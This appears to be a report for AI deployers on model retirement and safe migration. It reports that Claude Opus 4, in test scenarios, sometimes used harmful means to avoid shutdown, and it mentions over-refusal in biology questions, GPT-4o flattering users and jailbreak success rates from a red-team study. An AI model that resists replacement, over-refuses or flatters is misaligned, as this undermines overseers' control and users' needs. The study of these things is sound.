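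Customers with enough money may be able to delay losing a model. OpenAI says that some developers can arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and tells them to contact its sales team. AWS allows for a private arrangement between the customer and the model's maker. Neither option is guaranteed or has a published price, so an insurer that wants one should negotiate it long before the retirement notice arrives.

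### How long models last

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, collected the published dates for 141 dated snapshots of text models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral. Many of the snapshots were still in service, and leaving them out would have made models look shorter-lived than they are. They therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which counts those snapshots as having survived at least until now.

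The median snapshot lasted 16 months from release to retirement. OpenAI's lasted 18 months, Anthropic's 16, Mistral's 11 and Google's 10. Kim cites trackers that put the typical life at six to 12 months, which fits Google and Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

Zhang and colleagues could observe a final retirement notice for 46 models, and the median notice came 11 months after release. If the insurer takes three months after release to test a typical model and put it into service, it will receive the retirement notice eight months later and lose the model five months after that. The insurer then needs to budget and staff for testing a replacement every year, rather than treat each retirement as an emergency.

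The same data suggest that providers retire models so soon because they see little remaining demand. Zhang and colleagues tracked revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models from many companies by changing one line of code. By the time of the retirement notice, a model's share of revenue there had fallen to 2.5% of its peak. But OpenRouter's customers are the ones who find it easiest to leave, and Zhang and colleagues expect organisations with validated systems to move more slowly. A health insurer is therefore likely to be among the last users of a model that its maker believes few customers still use.

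### Anthropic's promise to keep the weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of publicly released models and of every model in significant internal use from then on. The company also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, to record any preferences the model expresses about future models, and to store the interview with the weights and a report on the model's deployment. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

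Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users value a particular old model, and researchers need old models to compare with new ones. The third reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, the company told Claude Opus 4 that it was about to be taken offline and replaced. The model mostly argued for its survival by ethical means, but sometimes turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic trains its models to respond better to such situations, and also wants to make actual retirement less threatening to them. The last reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

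Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement, but included requests that Anthropic standardise the process and give more help to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page for those users.

The promise has limited practical value for deployers because they cannot send requests to stored weights. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in proportion to their number. If the insurer discovered a year later that its assistant had mishandled a conversation, Anthropic could in principle load the old model and try to reproduce the failure, but the commitment does not entitle any customer to ask for that.

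Claude Opus 3 has been treated better than any other retired model so far. It was the first to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paid subscribers to its chat service and, on request, to developers through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company intended to grant those requests liberally. In its interview, the model had expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic set up a newsletter for it to publish weekly essays for an initial three months. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it.

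Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers were fond of it, but has not committed to doing the same for other models, so deployers can't rely on the case as a precedent. Access on request also differs from a service that guarantees its speed and how long it will remain available.

### The argument over the promise

The most obvious gap is that the promise covers only "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It ends just when a customer might most want someone to hold the weights, and a failed company's creditors may regard them as property to sell. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Mowshowitz praises the policy as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he also raises this gap. He suggests that Anthropic could arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closed, and to guard them until it was safe to release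 them.

Others wanted Anthropic to publish the weights of its retired models. Mowshowitz calls that unreasonable because it would expose trade secrets. He would prefer continued access to the major old models, even if it were slow and expensive. He thinks the goodwill and the research would justify the cost, though he concedes he does not know how large it is.

The interviews drew more doubt. Several people Mowshowitz quotes did not believe that Sonnet 3.6 was neutral about its retirement, because it had sounded distressed when they talked to it. One proposed that outsiders conduct some of the interviews, since recent Claude models seem more reserved with Anthropic's staff. Mowshowitz doubts that either version is the real one. A model adapts to whoever is talking to it, so a sympathetic outsider may draw out distress just as an official interviewer draws out calm. That seems right, and it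 makes a single interview weak evidence of what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Conducting many interviews under different conditions, as Mowshowitz suggests, would at least show how much the answers vary.

The programmer Simon Willison, also quoted there, supports archiving the weights but dismisses the welfare argument. He considers a current language model a "stateless bag of floating point numbers" with no stake in whether anyone runs it. The disagreement matters little for the promise to keep the weights, which the research argument supports on its own. It matters more for the interviews and the newsletter, which would be hard to justify to someone who shares Willison's view.

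Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare argument seriously but objects to the safety one. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy because the alternative might provoke its AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have deployed that AI. He also argues that keeping the promise would be reckless if a deployed model turned out to be able to help build biological weapons. Anthropic would need to shut the model down quickly, and as long as the weights existed, someone could steal them or the model might copy itself. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it should not have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

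Haggstrom's example identifies a real omission, since the published commitment has no exception for a dangerous model. But Anthropic could add an exception for extreme danger and keep the promise for everything else, so the omission does not show that the whole promise was a mistake. As a compromise, one reader of his essay suggested that the company hold the weights offline in a secure facility, let safety researchers study them for a time and then delete them.

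### GPT-4o and the users who wanted to keep it

Providers write their retirement policies for developers. People who used GPT-4o through ChatGPT had much less warning. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had more of the warmth people had missed.

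| Who was using GPT-4o | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business, enterprise and education customers, in custom versions of ChatGPT only | 29 January 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 64 days |
| Developers using the ChatGPT version through the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Developers using the two later dated snapshots | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

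OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that users did not have to do anything, because OpenAI moved their conversations and custom chatbots to newer models automatically. Users who wanted to keep the old model complained about this. They could not switch to using it through the API either. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI never released a dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o that ChatGPT users had known. After the API version of that model closed in February, the newest remaining snapshot was from November 2024.

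Wu studied the protest movement around the hashtag #keep4o and collected 61,846 original posts from X, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model then sorted the posts by subject, stated reasons and demands. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, and a post could count under two headings. Of these, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with the model, 31% its style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement.

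The demands went beyond the hashtag. Of the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called on it to keep or restore access. A fifth objected to changes in the model's behaviour while it was still available. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. About 12% asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better substitute, and only 1% sought compensation.

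These figures come from committed supporters of one model, so they can't be used to judge how ChatGPT users in general felt. The average account wrote almost ten posts, so a fairly small group produced much of the material. The sorting is also provisional. Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing five language models and one human reader on 200 posts. Agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. GPT-4o mini did the original sorting, and OpenAI will retire it along with GPT-4o on 14 January, so researchers can repeat the coding with the same model only until then.

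Users' attachment to GPT-4o does not prove that OpenAI should have kept it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and the company later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Some of what people missed may have been behaviour that OpenAI had good reason to change. But a sudden change can be hard on people who have come to depend on a model for support, and 15 days is little time to prepare.

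The insurer's members are in a similar position to ChatGPT's users. When a provider retires a model, it notifies the deployer, but OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS do not ask deployers in their policies to tell anyone else. A member who has talked to the assistant every week through a long illness may notice a change in its manner without knowing the cause. The insurer has to decide whether to tell members about the switch, and it could use part of its own notice period to do so.

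## Moving to a replacement model and testing its safety

A retirement notice gives a deployer a fixed time to choose a replacement, test it and switch. The best evidence on how deployers use that time is a study Kim published in September 2026. It uses data from GitHub, a site where developers store code and each saved change, or commit, has a date and a short message. Kim searched for messages about leaving a retired model and collected 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Of these, 5,139 matched a retirement that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had officially announced. The timing results are based on the 3,933 that concerned a model already switched off.

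Kim estimates that developers made 82% of these migrations after the shutdown date, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%. The unadjusted share was 72%, which Kim corrected after two researchers read a sample of 300 commits and found that only 62% were real migrations, with more false matches before the shutdown than after. Only 9% of the late migrations came within a week of the shutdown, and 55% came within three months.

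The two researchers labelled only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product, so 82% is not the share of applications that broke. They classed another 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying up lists of models. Together, the 82% and 40% estimates suggest that about a third of all migrations were late repairs to something in use. Kim could see only public projects whose developers named the old model in their message. Companies with private code may migrate sooner, although popular projects in the sample were as late as obscure ones.

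Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and developers were late in 89% of migrations away from them. OpenAI usually gave longer notice for its models, and developers were late in 66% of migrations. When OpenAI closed its Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, after a full year's notice, about 14% of migrations were late. Kim's statistical model implies that doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late migration by a little over 60%.

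But that estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API. Leaving it meant rewriting code instead of changing a model name, which may have pushed developers to plan. Six months' notice evidently doesn't guarantee that people will move in time. OpenAI gave about that much for both gpt-4-vision-preview and gpt-4-turbo-preview, and the late shares were 97% and 59%. Across the 13 retirements that Kim compared, the link between notice and lateness narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

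When developers did move, most changed the model's name and little else. In 94% of migrations they had to edit the program because they had written the name into the code, not a settings file. Only 4.5% of the messages mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, and 11% of the changes added a line of test code. Some developers will have run tests without saying so, but these figures are low for a change that replaces the part of the product that writes the answers.

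In 14 of the 180 genuine migrations that the researchers read (8%), the old application had been failing silently. Its code caught the error from the retired model and returned a harmless-looking response instead. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Similarly, an insurer's assistant could reply "Sorry, please try again later" to a member who has just mentioned suicide, while the monitoring screen shows nothing unusual. An error from the model should therefore trigger an alarm as well as a safe reply.

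Kim's results also help in judging another organisation's preparations. Among projects that already had a software layer for switching between models, 70% of migrations were late. Another 85 projects went through at least two retirements and were late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones, although they fixed the later ones faster. A supplier that claims to support several providers or to have done this before has therefore not shown that it is ready. The date and results of its last test of a replacement model would be better evidence.

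### Whether safe behaviour carries over

Skipping the tests would matter less if a successor reliably behaved as safely as the model it replaced. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested this by giving the same 726 prompts to two generations of models from four developers. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote the prompts to draw out help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. Human raters gave the responses 82,256 ratings for harm. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

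| Older model → newer model | All attacks | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large (Mistral) | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni (Alibaba) | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

The OpenAI row shows how much the effect of switching models depends on the product. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would have slightly improved safety for a deployer with a text-only assistant, but attacks with images would have succeeded three times as often for a deployer whose customers upload photographs. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often than the older ones, which may explain part of the rise.

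Seventeen people rated the first generation and 12 rated the second, so a stricter second panel could explain some of the increase, but not why the rates rose for two developers and fell for the other two. The prompts were all in English, and each conversation had a single turn. The models are also old now, so the figures are better evidence of how much rates can change between releases than of which current model is safest.

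More reassuringly, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that over-refusal (declining a harmless request) and harmful compliance (giving unsafe content in reply to a toxic request) were both fairly stable within a model family. The study audited 21 models with downloadable weights on four public test sets, collecting more than 7.1 million responses. Across models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated. On a set of hate-speech prompts, three generations of Meta's small Llama models never exceeded 0.11% harmful compliance, and three generations of Alibaba's small Qwen models each refused about 3% of the set's harmless prompts.

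Al Hasan and Biswas use "stable" to mean that models differ less within families than between them. Rates can still change considerably within a family. On the same hate-speech set, over-refusal in the Llama models rose from 6.6% to 17.1%, then fell to 8.6%. The test for a difference between families also fell short of significance (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance) because there were so few generations per family.

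The two sets of findings are compatible. Ford and colleagues' results also show a stable ranking, with Claude the hardest family to attack in both generations and Pixtral the easiest, even though Claude's rate doubled. A ranking of families helps a deployer choose a provider, but a deployer moving from one Claude model to the next needs to know about the doubling. The prompts also differed, and a model can keep refusing plain requests while becoming easier to trick. Ford and colleagues used tricks such as role play and text hidden in images, whereas the audit used mostly plain toxic or borderline requests.

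The low, flat figures for harm also depend partly on which AI model judged the responses. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, whose results were almost perfectly correlated for over-refusal (0.99) but only weakly correlated for harmful compliance (0.36). Llama 3.1's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports that safety did not improve steadily over four generations of Google's Gemma models, though it used only three runs per model. A new release can also become too cautious. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on protein-design requests at three levels of biological risk. They scored each model by the share of high-risk requests it refused minus the share of harmless requests it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and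 was no better at detecting high-risk requests. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggested to Weidener and colleagues that the refusals came from the provider's service rather than the model's own reasoning. A deployer should therefore test through the same interface its product will use, including any filters.

None of these studies measured whether a model notices an indirect sign of distress in a question about a bill, which is what the insurer most needs to know. The successor from the same family is a sensible first candidate, but the insurer still has to test it.

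### Choosing candidates and freezing the cases

*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku as the model neared retirement. Verint's question-answering system handled 5.3 million chats a month on it. The team started with 11 models that had passed internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. It dropped two that could not reliably produce the required output format, three that it could not confidently call more accurate than the old model, and one that was too slow. It chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system had to process files.

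Those steps are in a sensible order, because the checks that need few resources come first. The team used the rate of wrong answers as a stand-in for harm. That may be enough for a tool that mainly supports call-centre staff, but an insurer whose members may be suicidal needs separate safety cases.

The insurer should settle those cases, and what counts as a failure in each, before anyone sees the new model's results. Otherwise it will be tempting to dismiss an awkward failure. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose writing the requirements as "production contracts", which group the tests by type of risk and give each group its own pass mark, so better answers about billing cannot make up for worse ones about self-harm. In their small trial of seven Claude models on 25 coding prompts, code for logins and databases stayed fairly stable between versions, while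 responses to tasks with a strict output format changed more. They admit that they chose their pass marks by intuition, and nobody yet has a good method for setting them.

A useful test set contains ordinary conversations, hard ones and every failure the insurer has seen. It should also include a few cases with an obvious right answer, such as the 15 requests Weidener and colleagues used that any well-calibrated model should refuse. If the new model fails one of these, the insurer should first check that it has connected the test correctly. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning the set whenever the model, the instructions, the ranking of search results or the underlying documents change substantially.

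A fixed test set becomes less informative as people adjust the product to pass it. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, therefore pairs the fixed set with new cases at each update. The insurer could ask nurses to write 100 new conversations for each migration and hide them from the staff who adjust the instructions.

A deployer needs to check its automatic graders on its own data, because they can miss more errors there than on a public test set. At Verint, three people graded 146 answers by hand to compare the company's automatic graders with human judgment. Even the best grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of the wrong answers on the company's own test set, compared with 10% on a public set.

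### Running the old model against itself

A model can give different answers to the same message, so it may pass a safety test today and fail it tomorrow even if nothing has changed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models under 20 combinations of settings. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the decision to refuse, partly help or comply changed at least once. Even at temperature zero, where answers should vary least, the decision changed for 5% to 12% of requests across five runs, partly because the AI judging the responses was inconsistent.

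In Larsen's tests, responses were most consistent for self-harm requests, but there were only 15 of these, and they asked for harmful help instead of hinting at distress. Larsen also found that responses were less consistent when the model was more inclined to comply, which suggests that borderline cases need the most repeat tests. The insurer may be unable to reduce this variation, because many current models do not let customers set the temperature.

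To measure this noise, the insurer runs the old model on the whole set twice and counts the cases that passed the first time and failed the second. If there are a dozen, it should expect about a dozen apparent new failures from any replacement, even an identical one. If there are only two, a dozen new failures from the replacement would be a warning. The insurer can do this only while the old model still works, so it should do it early in the notice period.

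Two runs measure the noise in the set as a whole but reveal little about any single case. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats each case as having its own unknown pass rate and updates an estimate of it after every run. If every pass rate is equally plausible at the start, r passes in n runs give a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution. After five passes in five runs, the probability that the true pass rate is above 95% is only 26%. Reaching a probability of 95% would take 58 passes in a row.

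Running every case 58 times would be expensive, so Kher and colleagues assign each new run to the case where it should reduce uncertainty most. On two sets of tasks for AI agents, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than spreading them evenly, but it gave little advantage on a set of harmful prompts that the model nearly always refused. If the insurer's old model passes almost everything, the insurer can give every case the same few runs and add more for any case that fails even once.

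### Comparing the two models case by case

The next step is to run both models on the same cases, with the same instructions, and compare the results case by case. Comparing only total scores can hide cases where the new model does worse, as Xu and Wu (2026) show in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. They put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its pass rate fell by a statistically significant amount of at least 20 percentage points. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, yet 8.3% of its questions became reliably worse. Every comparison they made showed both reliable gains and reliable losses.

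Xu and Wu also checked what a deployer would have seen from a single run of each model. Across all comparisons, 175 questions appeared to go from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were reliable losses over the full 50 runs, and the single run missed another 115. Xu and Wu had deliberately picked tests that the models sometimes fail, and none was about safety, so the insurer should not expect the same percentages. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports a similar problem in much smaller models, where a single run missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. It recommends running each question at least three times.

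The insurer has to run the whole set of cases, rather than save effort by testing only those predicted to get worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines possible warning signs, such as a model's confidence in its answer, and finds none that works for every kind of task.

Suppose it has extended its original 100 self-harm conversations to 1,000 safety cases, adding some about medication, privacy and abuse. The old model fails 20 of them and the new one fails 22. A manager who saw only those totals would probably approve the switch, but the individual results are more worrying.

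| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model passes** | 966 | 14 |
| **Old model fails** | 12 | 8 |

The old model handled 980 cases safely, and the new one fails 14 of those, or 1.4%. It also fixes 12 cases that used to fail. The outcome changed in 26 cases, although the total number of failures rose by only two. *RADE* uses the share of cases whose outcome changes as a simple measure of drift, here 2.6%. This measure helps identify cases to review, but it counts improvements as well as new failures.

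McNemar's test is the standard way to compare two systems on the same pass-or-fail cases. It leaves out the 974 cases on which the models agree and tests whether the 14–12 split among the other 26 is more uneven than chance would explain. The statistic is the squared difference between the two groups divided by their sum, (14 − 12)² / (14 + 12) = 0.15, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.85, so a split at least this uneven would occur 85% of the time if neither model were more likely to fail.

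These results give the insurer no sign that the new model fails more often overall, but they don't establish that the two models are equally safe. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the failure rate runs from 0.8 percentage points lower to 1.2 points higher. At the upper end, the new model would fail about 60% more often than the old one. With 26 changed cases, the exact test would have reached significance only at a split of 19 to 7 or worse.

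McNemar's test also gives every failure the same weight. Suppose the old model missed five of the 100 self-harm conversations, and the new model misses those five and five more, which are among its 14 new failures. The number missed has doubled to ten, but a test on those 100 cases alone gives a p-value of 0.06, still short of significance. Requiring statistical significance before blocking a release is therefore a poor rule when the failures are rare and serious.

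### Inspecting every new failure

A reviewer should therefore read all 14 conversations. Running each case another 20 times on both models will show which failures are noise. The reviewer can then look for mistakes by the grader and for changes in format. Format changes can account for much of a decline. Xu and Wu measured a fall of 3.9 points in instruction-following from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points when they tolerated small differences in formatting.

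Whether a formatting slip is harmless depends on the software that reads the answer. If the insurer's software passes a conversation to a nurse only when it finds an exact label, a model that writes the label slightly differently may respond kindly to the member without alerting anyone. The insurer could fix that by making its software accept small variations in the label. The problem is more serious if the model fails to recognize the member's distress.

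The 12 improvements also count. If the old model will soon be unavailable, the insurer can't keep it and has to compare the new model with other candidates or with switching the feature off. A reasonable policy would be to block the release for any confirmed new failure involving self-harm, and to allow a few new failures in less serious categories if the improvements outweigh them.

### What a run without failures proves

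For some behaviour, such as encouraging a member to self-harm, the insurer will want to see no failures at all. Even then, the true failure rate may not be zero. By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. No failures in 3,000 trials therefore supports a rate below about 0.1%, because a system with a true rate of 0.1% would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure.

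The insurer has about 3,650 conversations a year with members at risk. A failure rate of 0.1% would mean three or four harmful replies a year, and the test cannot rule out a rate just below 0.1%. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running 100 conversations 30 times each produces 3,000 results but covers only 100 situations. If all 100 are in English, repeating them won't show whether the model fails when a member writes in Spanish. Real conversations would be better, but at ten a day the insurer would need 300 days to collect 3,000, and Anthropic's notice period is 60 days. Most of the conversations will therefore have to be written for the test, and the 0.1% figure applies to conversations like those and may not hold for members' real ones.

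### Re-tuning the instructions and filters

The comparison should start with the old instructions, because they may work well enough. Verint's team tried several ways of adapting its instructions to Nova 2 Lite and found none clearly better than the version written for Claude 3 Haiku. A rewrite by Amazon's automatic tool seemed to help slightly on Verint's questions but reduced accuracy on the public set. Another automatic method reduced errors on Verint's questions, partly because the model answered "I don't know" more often, but it brought no improvement on the public set. Writing key instructions in capital letters looked promising but needed more testing.

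Some changes are unavoidable, such as removing settings that the new model rejects. Qwen3-32B at first had trouble with Verint's output format, and the team fixed this by adding examples to the instructions. The insurer may also have to adjust its filter thresholds, since an old filter may block the wording a new model uses for a safe reply.

After each change, the insurer should rerun the whole set, not just the 14 failures. An instruction to take hints of distress more seriously could fix all 14 but also send hundreds of members with ordinary billing complaints to a nurse. When the results look good, the insurer tests the model on the 100 hidden conversations. If the model does much worse on those, the staff have probably fitted the instructions to the cases they could see.

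### Releasing the new model in stages

Before any member sees the new model's replies, the insurer can run it in shadow mode, where each real message goes to both models but the member receives only the old one's answer. Nurses then review every conversation that one model flagged and the other did not. In two weeks this would cover about 140 conversations with members at risk. If both models miss a member at risk, nobody will notice unless a nurse happens to read the conversation. After the first reply, the member is responding to the old model, so later turns are a weaker test of the new one. Shadow mode also doubles the model bill and sends health data to a second model, which the insurer's privacy terms must allow.

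The insurer then moves a small share of conversations to the new model and increases it in steps. This helps find crashes, slow replies and complaints, but it is a poor way to find rare harm. At 1% of traffic, the new model would handle 100 conversations a day, and about one every ten days would involve a member at risk. At 10% of traffic, there would be one such conversation a day. Over two weeks at that level, a model that misses 10% of at-risk members would miss 1.4 on average, and one that misses 5% would miss 0.7. That difference is far too small to detect, so two weeks without problems at 10% of traffic cannot replace the test set.

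The insurer can return to the old model only while the provider still runs it, so the last stage should finish before the retirement date. With 60 days' notice, the insurer might spend ten days on freezing the cases and measuring noise, 15 on comparing the models and reading failures, ten on re-tuning, and 20 on shadow mode and staged release, leaving five in reserve. This schedule is tight even for an insurer that already has its test set, and probably impossible for one that has to write 1,000 cases first.

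### Keeping the record

The record should let someone who was not involved check the decision. It should include the exact model names and dates, the instructions and settings, the cases, every answer from both models, the grader's verdicts and the reasons for accepting each new failure. Chishti and colleagues saw why the exact version matters when a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and failed one the next. The web page they used did not show a precise version, so they could only suspect that Anthropic had changed something.

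Full answers are more useful to the insurer than scores because it can grade them again later. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 of their model responses so that anyone can rescore them under a different rule, even after OpenAI retires the models.

### When the old model is already gone

Kim's figures suggest that many deployers begin this work after the shutdown date. These deployers should first check whether a cloud reseller still offers the old model. The reseller's filters and settings may differ from the original provider's, but a slightly imperfect comparison between the old model and its replacement is much better than none.

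If no copy of the old model is running, the next best option is to use its saved answers. The insurer can send the old inputs to the new model and have the same grader judge both sets of answers without knowing which model wrote them. McNemar's test still works on the results. The insurer cannot rerun the old model to measure how much its answers vary, so it won't know how many of the apparent new failures are due to chance. It can partly make up for this by running the new model several times and concentrating on cases that fail repeatedly. With logs of real conversations, it should compare one reply at a time, giving the new model the conversation up to that point, because the member's later messages were responses to the old model.

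An insurer that kept only the old model's total score cannot tell which cases changed. If the old model recognised 95 of 100 conversations and the new one recognises 92, chance could explain the difference, because a score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

Without a usable baseline, the insurer should treat the replacement as a new product. Nurses decide what a safe reply to each case would be and set the pass mark, and the insurer runs several candidate models on the same cases to compare them with one another. During the first weeks, it could send any conversation that contains certain words straight to a nurse, whatever the model decides, and have nurses read many more of the others than usual. It should also record that it never compared the new model with the old one, because a later reviewer might otherwise take a passing score as evidence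 that nothing got worse.

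## Preparing for a shutdown with little or no notice

Sixty days is a tight schedule for testing a replacement model, and technology companies that closed in a hurry have given their customers much less time. The table covers six shutdowns since 2013. Only the Moxie robot used language models, but customers in all six cases depended on computers that someone else controlled.

| Service | Notice | Reason | Outcome |
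|---|---|---|---|
| Nirvanix, file storage for companies (2013) | Two weeks, later extended to four | Ran out of money | Entered Chapter 11 after two weeks. IBM helped customers move their files |
| 2e2, data centres and IT services (2013) | None for some services, days for the data centres | Insolvency | Administrators asked customers for nearly £1m. A buyer took over the data centres, but large customers had left |
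| Parse, servers behind mobile apps (2016–17) | 12 months | Its owner, Facebook, wanted the resources elsewhere | Parse released its server code. It published no count of the apps that moved |
| UKCloud, hosting for public bodies (2022) | None before liquidation, then about four months of continued service at most | Insolvency | Prices rose sevenfold. All customers had moved by February 2023 |
| Google Cloud IoT Core, connections for smart devices (2022–23) | 12 months | Google said partners could serve customers better | Google offered migration through partners. Devices still on the service would lose their connection |
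| Moxie, a companion robot for children (2024) | "Within days", in the end about seven weeks | An investor withdrew | Its maker released a version with fewer features. A new company later acquired the rights |

The length of the notice depended mainly on whether the provider still had money. Facebook had bought Parse for $85 million, according to Android Police (2016), and could afford to run it for another year after losing interest in it. Google could do the same with IoT Core, whose closure Hill (2022) reported a year ahead. The Stack pointed out that even a year can be short for a company that has built the service into products it has already sold, because it has to update every device before the deadline.

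Nirvanix's customers learned of its closure in an email on 17 September 2013. The company left its website unchanged for another ten days, according to InfoQ's *Cloud Storage Provider Nirvanix Shutting Down* (2013). Nirvanix had raised $70 million from investors, including $25 million in the previous year, and the commentator Ben Kepes conceded that it would have passed most customers' financial checks. A deployer can therefore vet a provider carefully and still have only weeks to leave.

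### What customers of insolvent providers paid for time

Customers of 2e2 had to pay for time to prepare for its shutdown. The company entered administration, a British insolvency procedure in which outside managers take control, on 28 January 2013. Within two weeks the administrators had run out of cash. Digital Health's *2e2 customers to stump up £1m* (2013) reports that the administrators asked the 20 largest customers for £40,000 each and smaller ones for £4,000, and threatened to close the data centres at once unless they raised enough by 5 pm on 8 February.

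The money that 2e2's administrators requested from customers would keep the data centres running only until 15 February. Returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks, according to the administrators' letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom* (2013). A buyer took over on the last day covered by the request and kept the 150 data-centre staff. By then the Atomic Weapons Establishment and 2e2's largest managed-services customer, an NHS trust, had left, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). Several hundred customers remained, and their service was never interrupted.

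The UK government stepped in when UKCloud failed, because hospitals, police forces and ministries used it. A court put the company into liquidation on 25 October 2022 and appointed an official receiver to run it. The government promised to cover the receiver's costs and any claims against him. Quin (2022), in *Notification of Contingent Liabilities*, told Parliament that an ordinary liquidation would not have protected public services in this way.

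Customers still had to pay for the service, and about two weeks after the liquidation they learned that prices had risen sevenfold from 1 November. A firm that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000. *Cabinet Office warned of 'serious risk' to services* (Trendall, 2022) attributes the rise to the liquidator's legal duty not to run the company at a loss. One supplier of NHS software had worked out before the collapse that moving would take three months, but the government expected to fund the service for about six weeks.

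All of UKCloud's customers eventually moved off the service. A minister reported no unexpected disruption to public services, according to Data Center Dynamics. It helped that most government departments had left before the liquidation, possibly because of warnings. The Stack cites a report from a year earlier that officials were advising departments against UKCloud, which the government denied at the time. *Cabinet Office counts cost of UKCloud collapse* (Trendall, 2024) reports that the collapse had cost the government £17.5 million by May 2024. A private insurer has little reason to expect similar help with its chat assistant.

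An exit budget should therefore cover a period of very high prices. If the insurer pays $20,000 a month for its model, three months after an increase like UKCloud's would cost $420,000 instead of $60,000. That may still be cheaper than a rushed replacement.

### Released code and exported data

Parse helped its customers continue without it by releasing an open-source server that did most of what the paid service had done, and a tool for moving their data into an ordinary database. Within a year 134 people had contributed to the server's code, and several hosting companies offered to run it, according to InfoQ's *The Last Days of Parse* (2017). Customers who did nothing would lose their data for good when Parse began switching off apps on 30 January 2017.

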